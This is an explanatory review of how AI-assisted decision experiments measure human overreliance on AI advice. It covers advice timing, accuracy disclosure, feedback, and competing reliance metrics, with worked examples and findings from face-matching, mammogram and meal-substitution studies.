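# How Advice Timing, Accuracy Disclosure and Feedback Change Overreliance Results in AI-Assisted Decision Experiments

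## How AI-assisted decision experiments work

In an AI-assisted decision experiment, people make a series of judgments with recommendations from an AI system, and researchers record how the recommendations affect their answers. The person always makes the final decision. This reproduces, on a small scale, an arrangement that hospitals, courts and lenders often want because leaving a diagnosis or a bail decision entirely to software raises safety, legal and ethical objections. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the study designs in over 100 papers on the subject. Participants in those studies predicted whether defendants would reoffend, assessed loan applications, interpreted chest X-rays and estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture.

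Much of this research examines how often people follow the AI's advice when it is wrong, an error that researchers call overreliance. The rate depends on the people, the AI and procedural details of the session, such as whether the advice appears before or after the participant has answered, whether anyone tells the participant how accurate the AI is, and whether the participant finds out afterwards whose answer was right. Together, such design choices make up the experiment's setup.

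### One case from start to finish

For example, a participant might see photographs of two faces and have to decide whether they show the same person. Each pair of photographs is one case. An AI system recommends an answer, called the advice, which appears on the screen as "different people". The participant looks again, clicks "different people" and moves on to the next pair. In some experiments, a message reveals the correct answer before the next pair appears. A session might contain 40 pairs, and the experimenter, who knows the correct answers, might have chosen them so that the AI gets 8 wrong, which are the only pairs where overreliance can happen.

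In many experiments, including *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), participants first complete each task alone, then receive advice and can change their answer. If the participant and the AI both end up at "different people", only the first answer shows the researcher whether the participant switched to that view or held it all along. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review that mapped the order of events in 105 studies, uses "predict" to mean solving the task from the case alone and "decide" to mean combining the case with the assistance.

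In some experiments, the experimenters write the recommendations themselves and present them as the output of an AI system, which is called the Wizard of Oz method. This lets them control how many errors the "AI" makes and of what kind, though Lai and colleagues warn that unrealistic simulations weaken the results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance with behavioral data and found simulated AI in 7 of them. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies, and people with relevant expertise took part in 2.

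### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Each case with advice can end in one of four ways.

| | Final answer follows the advice | Final answer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance on oneself |

If the two photographs show different people and the AI recommends "same person", a participant who answers "same person" has overrelied on the AI. If the AI recommends "different people" and the participant answers "same person", the participant has underrelied on it. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the usual definition in the field.

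All of these terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A participant can distrust a system and still follow its advice, or trust it and still overrule it on a particular pair of faces. Raees and Papangelis therefore argue that trust scores can't replace a record of how people responded to right and wrong advice.

Researchers disagree about some of the definitions in the table. A participant who accepts all the advice is classed as relying on it appropriately whenever the AI is right, which is nearly always if the AI is very accurate. Some researchers therefore reserve "appropriate" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Others define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when the participant's first answer was correct, the advice was wrong and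 the participant changed the answer. Someone who mistakes two strangers for the same person, and keeps that answer after seeing the AI make the same mistake, has overrelied under the broad definition but not under this one.

The choice of count affects how a figure should be read. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, uses the narrow count and reports that wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. This low figure leaves out every question on which a team was already wrong and the AI confirmed the error. The narrow count also requires a first answer, so a study that never asks for one must use the broad count.

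Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that the usual definition judges people with hindsight. A participant who can only guess at a blurry pair of photographs is sensible to follow an AI that is right nine times in ten, but the usual definition counts the tenth case as overreliance. They argue that it conflates a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right with an inability to tell when the AI's answer is better than one's own. They propose comparing participants with an ideally rational person who has the same information, and weighing each failing by how much it worsens decisions. The objection is a good one if the aim is to judge whether participants behaved foolishly, but a hospital that wants to know how many AI errors get past its doctors can still use the usual definition.

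Overreliance and underreliance may also do unequal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the error to design against first when community health workers consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer can fall back on training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This priority assumes that those alternatives are adequate. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of harm from underreliance, in which a doctor dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis and so contributes to deaths that the advice could have prevented.

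### Timing, accuracy disclosure and feedback

An experimenter who has chosen a task and an AI still has to decide when the participant will see the advice. Researchers have tried a good many arrangements:

- Concurrent advice appears together with the case, before the participant has given any answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this the AI-first workflow.
- In a two-step design the participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Other names for it are "human-first", "sequential" and "update".
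- On-demand advice appears only if the participant asks for it.
- Conditional advice appears only when it contradicts the first answer.
- Delayed advice arrives after an enforced wait. One experiment in the survey by Lai and colleagues made participants wait 30 seconds.
- Selective advice appears when an algorithm estimates that it will help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built and tested a system of this type.

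Experimenters often compare several ways of giving advice in one study, along with a group that gets none. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) had four groups: no AI, advice before the participant's decision, advice after the participant's first answer, and a random mixture of the three.

Reviews differ on which arrangement is normal. Lai and colleagues describe the typical study as one where participants see the model's prediction and follow or ignore it, and they list only seven papers in which participants answered first. In the newer review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 studies used a sequential protocol, where participants answer first, and 4 used a concurrent one (some used both). Part of the difference is probably due to selection, because the newer review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance, and several of the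 measures for that require a first answer.

Accuracy disclosure is what the experimenter tells participants about the AI's overall accuracy. The experimenter can say nothing, give a general warning that the system makes mistakes, or state its accuracy, for example "this system is correct on 80% of pairs". Some studies also report more specific figures, such as the false positive rate, which in the face task would be the share of different-person pairs that the AI wrongly calls a match. A confidence score is different because it describes a single recommendation.

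Stated accuracy usually comes from a test on other data, so it may differ from observed accuracy, which is the share of correct advice on the cases the participant works through. Experimenters can deliberately make the two match or differ. For example, if the AI gives wrong advice on 8 of 40 cases, its observed accuracy is 80%, so a stated accuracy of 80% matches the session and a stated accuracy of 95% is too high.

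The last choice is what feedback to give participants, and many experiments give none. Per-case feedback reveals the correct answer after each case, so participants learn immediately whether they and the AI were right. Summary feedback reports the AI's score, the participant's score, or both over a block of cases. Experimenters can also limit feedback to a practice round before the cases that count. The feedback people get in real occupations varies widely. A weather forecaster learns the outcome by the next day, whereas a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

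The three choices interact. A participant who gets feedback on each case can work out the AI's accuracy without being told it, while one who gets neither feedback nor this information has to judge the AI by other signs.

### Automation bias and the judge-advisor tradition

Researchers were studying these problems long before machine learning became common in offices and clinics. One line of work comes from human factors, the study of how people operate technical systems, and especially from aviation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces current worries to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), its disuse and its abuse. Around the same time, Mosier, Skitka and their collaborators were studying automation bias. Their definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in full, describes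 automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's output instead of checking. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka describes an early laboratory test. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit, about half of them with a computerized aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed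 all six.

The experimenters had told those students that the aid was not fully reliable and that the gauges were always correct. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but they still followed its errors. Underestimating a system's accuracy therefore does not by itself protect people from its mistakes. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Most current studies use "overreliance" to mean commission errors of this kind. They pay less attention to omission errors, because an experiment that shows advice on every case has no cases in which the AI fails to give any.

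The other line of work comes from psychology and did not originally involve machines. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person, the judge, makes a decision after hearing the opinion of another, the advisor. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) set out the framework in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) describe a typical study in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. Participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers and give a revised estimate. They can't choose whether to receive advice, they decide within minutes, and often the only consequence is a small payment for accuracy. The two-step design follows the same procedure but replaces the peer with an algorithm. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws on the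 same framework for research on language models.

Early cockpit researchers saw people rely too much on machines, while early judge-advisor researchers found that people give too little weight to each other's advice. The typical judge moves only about 30% of the way from their first estimate toward the advice, a tendency called egocentric discounting.

Anchoring is one reason the order of events could matter. When people anchor, the first answer or figure they encounter influences their later judgment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974 as a shortcut people use when estimating under uncertainty. An anchor can influence judgment even when it is irrelevant. *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (2017) argues that anchoring also occurs in judge-advisor experiments.

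Suppose the task is to guess the age of the person in a photograph, and the AI's estimate is 52. A participant who sees that estimate next to the face starts from 52 and may adjust too little. A participant who has already typed 40 starts instead from their own answer and may feel some commitment to it, so the same advice may move them less. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behavior that the researcher wants to observe. Himmelstein and Budescu, in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, say that the request alone acts like an experimental treatment.

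### What the experiments tell people who rely on human review

Organizations that use AI for serious decisions commonly keep a person in the process to notice when the system is wrong or biased and overrule it. Overreliance experiments are among the main sources of evidence on whether these reviewers do so. Lai and colleagues suggest that such studies could inform regulation on when AI may assist with a decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Washington policy research center CSET, says that automation bias has already contributed to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

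In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. A clinic would need its own evidence of how often its radiologists catch AI errors if its system errs far less often, or if they record their own reading before they see the AI's.

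## Measuring overreliance

The usual measures of reliance differ in how well they separate errors the advice caused from errors people would have made anyway, and in what the experiment must record.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a first answer | Needs the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ cases with wrong advice | No | Yes |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | No | No |
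| Switch fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases, counting only cases where the first answer differed from the advice | Yes | No |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers ÷ all cases, counting only cases where the first answer differed from the advice | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | Yes | No |
| Relative AI reliance | Correct final answers ÷ all cases, counting only cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right | Yes | Yes |
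| Relative self-reliance | Correct final answers ÷ all cases, counting only cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong | Yes | Yes |

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Agreement with wrong advice is the most direct measure of overreliance in the broad sense, and it works with both concurrent advice and two-step designs. With on-demand advice, the researcher has to decide whether to count cases where the participant never asked for help. Including them lowers the rate because participants can't follow advice they haven't seen.

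The agreement fraction is a poor measure of overreliance because it counts accepted advice whether the advice was right or wrong. Suppose two people each judge 40 pairs of faces with an AI that is wrong on 8 of them. One rejects the advice only on those 8 pairs. The other accepts all 8 errors and rejects 8 recommendations that were right. Both have an agreement fraction of 80%, but only the second person overrelied on the AI.

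The switch fraction excludes cases where the participant already agreed with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement and switch fractions and adds accuracy with initial disagreement, which measures how often people ended up right after the AI contradicted them. Like the agreement fraction, the switch fraction doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, since switching to either raises it equally. A researcher interested in overreliance can calculate the switch fraction for wrong advice alone.

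Weight of advice applies when the answer is a number. If a participant guesses that someone is 40, sees an AI estimate of 52 and settles on 46, they have moved 6 of the 12 years toward the estimate, so the weight is 0.5. Participants in older advice experiments typically moved about 30% of the way, which here would mean answering about 43.6.

The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. Someone who moves from 50 to 53 after seeing 52 gets a weight of 1.5. Averages can also mislead, because a group's mean weight is 0.5 whether everyone moves halfway to the advice or half the group adopts it completely and the rest ignore it. The formula also does not include the correct answer. If the person in the photograph is 38, any movement from 40 toward 52 makes the answer worse, so a study of overreliance has to report the weight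 separately for cases where the advice was further off than the first answer.

### Three rates for the same behavior

A hypothetical participant receives wrong advice on 20 cases. Without the advice, they would make the same error as the AI on 8 cases and answer the other 12 correctly. After seeing the advice, they keep the 8 errors and switch to the AI's answer on 3 of the 12.

- Agreement with wrong advice is 11 out of 20, or 55%, because the final answer matches the AI's error on 8 + 3 cases.
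- The switch-based rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%.
- The rise over deciding alone is 15 percentage points, from 8 errors in 20 (40%) to 11 in 20 (55%).

The participant behaved in exactly one way, yet a headline could report overreliance of 55%, 25% or 15 points. The figures are linked by a simple formula. If *e* is the share of these cases on which the person would have made the AI's error anyway, and *s* is the rate of switching on the rest, then:

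agreement with wrong advice = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Here that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, and the second term, 0.15, is the rise.

The choice of measure can also change who looks more vulnerable. A more skilled participant might share only 4 of the 20 errors and switch on 4 of the other 16. This person agrees with wrong advice in 8 of 20 cases, or 40%, which looks better than the earlier participant's 55%. The switch-based rate is again 25%. The rise is 20 points, which looks worse than 15, because a more skilled person has more correct answers to lose. A comparison between novices and experts, or between easy and hard tasks, can therefore come out in either direction depending on the measure, even if people give way to the AI equally readily.

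### Reliance on the AI and reliance on oneself

When a task has two possible answers, the participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) exclude the four in which the first answer and the advice match. Keeping an answer that the AI has confirmed doesn't show whether the participant relied on the AI, and they treat changing a confirmed answer as a matter of collaboration. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* excludes the same four.

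The other four combinations give two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often participants accepted right advice when their initial answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they rejected wrong advice when their initial answer was right. In the invented example, relative self-reliance is 9 out of 12, or 75%, the complement of the 25% switch-based rate. Relative AI reliance can't be calculated for that example because all the advice is wrong.

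Neither measure means much alone, because a participant who never changes an answer scores perfectly on relative self-reliance and zero on relative AI reliance, and one who always follows the AI's advice gets the reverse scores.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Among participants who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people were good at recognizing wrong advice.

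A relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that participants switched to wrong advice in about 28% of the cases where their initial answer was right. They switched to right advice in about 30% of the cases where their initial answer was wrong. Together, these figures suggest that participants were reluctant to change their answers, and almost equally so whether the advice was good or bad.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI most. Its members switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to incorrect advice 30.5% of the time, so they were somewhat better than the first group at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. The increase in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant, and the change in relative self-reliance was not significant.

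Schemmer and colleagues also use the pair to work out when a person with AI advice outperforms the AI working alone. This happens when the person resists more AI errors than they refuse correct recommendations. If the invented participant, who resisted 9 errors, also started out wrong on 30 cases where the advice was right, they would have to accept more than 21 of those 30 recommendations to beat the AI. This assumes that the participant keeps their first answer whenever it matches the advice.

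Researchers quickly adopted relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 report the first measure and 9 report the second, compared with 8 each for the agreement and switch fractions. Two other studies use a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which keeps all eight combinations and sorts them by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

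### Finding out what people would have decided alone

The switch-based rate and the rise over deciding alone both depend on the answer a participant would have given without advice, which researchers cannot observe directly once the participant has seen the advice on that case.

The measures in the previous section depend on the two-step design because it records each person's unaided answer to every case before showing the AI's advice. But people may anchor on their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment, and they describe their measure as an approximation of real behavior. First answers also may not represent ordinary unaided work, since Green and Chen found that they were better in a two-step design than the answers of a group without AI. Asking for a first answer is also impractical in some workplaces.

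**Comparing with a group that has no AI.** Researchers can randomly assign some participants to work without AI. This doesn't change the task for the advised participants, so it suits concurrent advice. In the invented example, the unaided group would make the same error as the AI on 40% of the cases and the advised group on 55%, a rise of 15 percentage points.

However, the comparison shows only a net change. The advised group would also make 11 errors out of 20 if its members switched to the AI's answer on 5 of the 12 cases and avoided an error they would have made alone on 2 of the other 8. The switch-based rate would then be 42% instead of 25%, but neither group's average would change. The researcher can't tell which individuals switched or on which cases. Random differences between the groups add uncertainty, which matters most when the rise in errors is small.

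**Inferring the answer with a statistical model.** Tejeda, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers developed a model in 2022 that estimates switching under concurrent advice, where no first answer exists. It starts from cases that people complete without AI. From these it estimates each person's ability and each case's difficulty, and combines them into a probability, θ, that a given person would get a given case right alone:

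log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = *s* × ability − difficulty

In this equation, *s* describes how sharply the case separates skilled people from unskilled ones. The model then assumes that people keep an answer that matches the advice, and switch to the advice with probability α when it doesn't. If the task has *L* possible answers and the advice is wrong, the chance that an unaided person would make that same error is *q* = (1 − θ) ÷ (*L* − 1), and the chance that the final answer matches the advice is:

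*q* + (1 − *q*) × α

With two possible answers and θ = 0.6, the estimate of *q* is 0.4. The researcher then solves the formula from the invented example for α. If the observed agreement is 0.55, α is 0.25.

Tejeda and colleagues tested the model on noisy photographs that participants had to sort into 16 categories, such as dog, bear and truck. Sixty people alternated between blocks of 48 images with concurrent advice and blocks of 16 images without advice. Another 75 people used a two-step design, which let the researchers observe switching directly. The switching rates that the model inferred for the first group differed somewhat from those observed in the second, but they followed the same pattern. People switched more when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate.

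That is good support for the model in one easily understood task, where participants also learned the correct answer after every image. Its assumptions may hold less well elsewhere. It assumes that a person's unaided errors are spread evenly over all the wrong categories. If people and the AI both tend to mistake the same blurred dog for a bear, they will agree more often than the model predicts, and its estimate of reliance will include some of that coincidental agreement. The model also requires unaided answers to the same cases from comparable people, so researchers still have to collect some data without AI, though less of it.

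*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) takes a related approach. Its model uses people's independent decisions to estimate how a population weighs the features of a case. It assumes a new person weighs them as the average person does, and adjusts the estimate if that person's own first answers become available. It also assumes that unaided judgment follows a logistic formula, in which each feature pushes the decision one way or the other by a fixed amount. If people judge in some other way, the model will get their unaided answers wrong and therefore misestimate how far the AI moved them.

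### Grading by outcome or by strategy

All the measures of overreliance so far classify a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and argue that researchers should prefer strategy-graded reliance. Under that standard, following the AI is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, and inappropriate otherwise, regardless of the outcome in the particular case.

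They share Guo and colleagues' objection to judging people with hindsight, and also point out that grading by outcome can give opposite grades to the same decision. Two loan applications might have identical details, and the AI might predict that both borrowers will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who followed the advice both times would be graded as relying appropriately on the first application and overrelying on the second.

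The conflict is greatest when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. A participant who could not spot the AI's rare errors would do best by always following its advice, but would then follow every error and have an overreliance rate of 100%.

People can also score well on outcome-graded reliance while making poor decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Blake still gets almost half the images wrong. Fok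 and Weld conclude that researchers should judge a system mainly by how well the person and the AI perform together.

Strategy grading is difficult because the better choice depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only past accuracy should always follow whichever has the better record, the AI or their own judgment. Someone who can also judge the individual case may do better, as when an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because it is known to be unreliable there. The content of the advice can matter too. If an AI almost never raises a false alarm, a person can accept its alarms and concentrate on checking the cases it clears. Researchers grading strategies must therefore decide which of this information participants had and could reasonably have used, whereas outcome grading requires only the correct answers.

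That convenience is probably one reason outcome grading persists. All 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use schemes that depend on whether the advice was right. So does *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 study of explanations for AI advice. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, participants corrected it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Separating the results for right and wrong advice was useful here, because the overall score alone could have been mistaken for evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

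### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that the final answer matches the advice when the advice differs from the person's own answer. This is the switch fraction expressed as a probability. They add a target that researchers can calculate, which is the reliance level of an imaginary decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one more likely to be right. A person who follows the AI more often than this decision-maker overrelies, and one who follows it less often underrelies.

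Suppose, for example, that a participant's own answer differs from the AI's advice on 100 pairs of faces, and each correct final answer earns one point. The AI is right 80% of the time on the 50 blurry pairs, and the participant is right 70% of the time on the 50 sharp pairs. The participant follows the AI on 40 blurry pairs and 20 sharp ones.

| Way of deciding | Expected points | Guo and colleagues' term |
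|---|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 45 | |
| Always follow the AI | 55 | Rational baseline (the better of the two fixed policies) |
| Follow the AI on blurry pairs only | 75 | Rational benchmark |
| Follow the AI on 60 pairs, chosen as well as possible | 71 | Mis-reliant rational benchmark |
| The participant's actual choices | 61 | Behavioral performance |

The participant overrelies, following the AI on 60 pairs when the ideal decision-maker would follow it on 50. Combining the two sources of judgment can gain at most 75 − 55 = 20 points, and Guo and colleagues express losses as shares of this amount. The participant loses 75 − 71 = 4 points by following the AI too often, a *reliance loss* of 20%. The larger loss, 71 − 61 = 10 points, comes from following it on the wrong pairs, a *discrimination loss* of 50%.

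This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Explanations from the AI didn't improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants followed the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their scores very little, so persuading them to trust it less would hardly have helped. Most of the loss in their scores came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

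Researchers can also use the benchmark to find experiments that had little chance of showing a benefit. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was far better at the task than they were. Even the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed the AI, because the participants' own answers added little to the AI's advice. Their failure to outperform the AI is therefore weak evidence of how well people can use advice.

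The calculation is harder with real data than in the example. Most reviews and exam questions are unique, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on many identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same data used to score it. When every case is unique, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the outcomes in advance. This is the same hindsight they object to, and it can exaggerate the discrimination loss. They acknowledge that this method gives an upper bound, and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases and calculated a lower bound.

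The ideal decision-maker also knows the true odds for each type of case, which participants may never have had a chance to learn. A large loss can therefore reflect missing information as well as poor judgment. The method also requires each person's own answer, so it has the same problems as any method that collects or estimates one.

Finally, the benchmark applies only when the final answer is either the person's own or the AI's. It doesn't cover someone who guesses 40, sees the AI's answer of 52 and settles on 46. Guo and colleagues leave such numerical answers to future work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out a similar difficulty with language models, whose output can be partly correct. A person may sensibly keep one sentence and reject the next, so a single label of "followed" or "rejected" can't describe what they did.

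## Showing advice with the case or after a first answer

In experiments with members of the public, holding back the AI's advice instead of showing it with the case has sometimes made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but it has rarely made their final decisions more accurate overall.

### Anchoring on the advice and commitment to a first answer

Participants who see the advice with the case may anchor on it, which makes them more likely to err when the advice is wrong. Those who answer first may feel committed to their own answer and give too little weight to the advice, even when it is right.

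Suppose participants accept wrong advice in 50% of cases under concurrent advice and in 35% under a two-step design, where they answer before seeing the advice. Early advice may have misled the concurrent group, or answering first may have made the two-step group stubborn. Both explanations predict more agreement with the AI under concurrent advice, so a difference in agreement can't show which one is correct. The results for right advice help to tell them apart. Stubborn participants will also reject right advice more often, while participants who have thought harder about the case should mainly reject wrong advice.

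Seeing advice before answering can push people's estimates away from it. *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023) describes experiments by Rader and colleagues in which the advice was close to what a typical person would have estimated alone. Participants who saw it before answering ended up further from it, on average, than participants who answered first and then revised. Rader and colleagues suggest that people who see a figure first ask themselves whether the true answer is higher or lower, then move away from the figure in that direction. People with little confidence in the advice were more likely to do this. Classic anchoring experiments may find a pull toward the figure because they usually present an extreme one. The push can only occur with numerical estimates, because people can't move slightly away from a categorical answer such as "same person".

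### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, a step such as a checklist or diagnostic time-out that interrupts quick judgment and makes a person reason about the case.

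The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor from a second list. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different one.

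Each participant completed two blocks of 12 scored meals, with three wrong recommendations per block, and the setup changed between blocks. Some blocks had no AI. In others, the advice and an explanation appeared with the meal, in one version with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three setups held the same advice and explanation back:

- Participants gave a first answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer.
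- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Advice with the meal | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
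| Matched the AI's whole wrong recommendation, including the replacement | | 30% | 26% |

Holding the advice back reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points. People with no AI still did far better on the same meals. The difference in the last row is smaller and not statistically significant, so the evidence for an effect depends on whether matching the AI means choosing the same ingredient or the same complete swap.

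The figures for held-back advice combine all three setups (a first answer, a button and a wait). Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, but each block had only three wrong recommendations, so they could easily have missed one. Their results support holding advice back in some form, but don't show that any one setup works by itself.

Holding back the advice hardly changed accuracy over all the meals, even though participants did much better when the AI was wrong. The published averages imply that they did worse when it was right, picking the correct ingredient on roughly 67% of those meals, compared with roughly 72% when the advice appeared immediately. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss canceled most of the gain.

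The benefit may also differ between people. Among participants who said they enjoy demanding mental work, acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not significant. Participants also rated the setups that held advice back as more complex.

### On-demand and conditional advice in face matching

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested on-demand and conditional advice separately. Participants recruited online in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face recognition model that was right on 37 of the 40 pairs in each block (92.5%). The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them how accurate it was.

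In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs and received no feedback. The advice appeared with the photographs in half of the blocks, and participants had to press a key to see it in the others. They did so on 27% of the pairs in those blocks. Overall accuracy was about the same in both setups. Participants did slightly better with concurrent advice when the AI was right and somewhat better with on-demand advice when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant.

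Participants followed advice they had asked for more often than concurrent advice. But they chose which pairs to ask about, and probably asked when they were unsure, so this difference doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting. A fair comparison must include the pairs they didn't ask about. On those pairs, they avoided some of the AI's errors but made mistakes that correct advice could have prevented.

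**Similarity ratings on demand.** In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's advice ("match" or "mismatch") with the photographs. The AI's similarity rating for the two faces, a percentage, appeared either immediately or on request. Participants requested it on 12.6% of pairs, and more often when the advice was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). On the pairs where they requested the rating, they followed the AI less often and made more errors when its advice was right.

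Kokje and colleagues conclude that people request a rating when they doubt the advice, and that showing ratings on demand reduced overreliance. The evidence for this reduction is weak because the improvement on pairs with wrong advice was not significant. Overall accuracy did not differ between the two setups either. The recommendation was always visible, so the experiment can't show what happens when people judge the faces before seeing it.

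**Conditional advice.** In the third experiment, 86 participants each completed one block without AI, one with concurrent advice and one with conditional advice. In the conditional block they answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and answered again only if it contradicted their first answer. The researchers had told them how this worked and that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

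| Share of all decisions in the block | Concurrent advice | Conditional advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice they had seen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Gave a first answer that matched the AI's error, so saw no advice | | 1.92% |
| Total final answers matching the AI's error | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |

In the first row, conditional advice appears to cut overreliance by more than half. In the third row, participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often under conditional advice. Both rows are correct, but the first excludes every pair in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

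The percentages look small because they are shares of all decisions, and the AI was wrong on only 7.5% of the pairs. Across the 86 participants, that gives 258 decisions per setup in which the AI was wrong. Participants gave the AI's wrong answer in about 73 of these (28%) under concurrent advice and 97 (38%) under conditional advice. The 97 consist of 66 first answers that already matched the AI's wrong answer and 31 switches from a right answer to a wrong one. The switch-based rate is 16%, or 31 of the 192 decisions in which the first answer was right.

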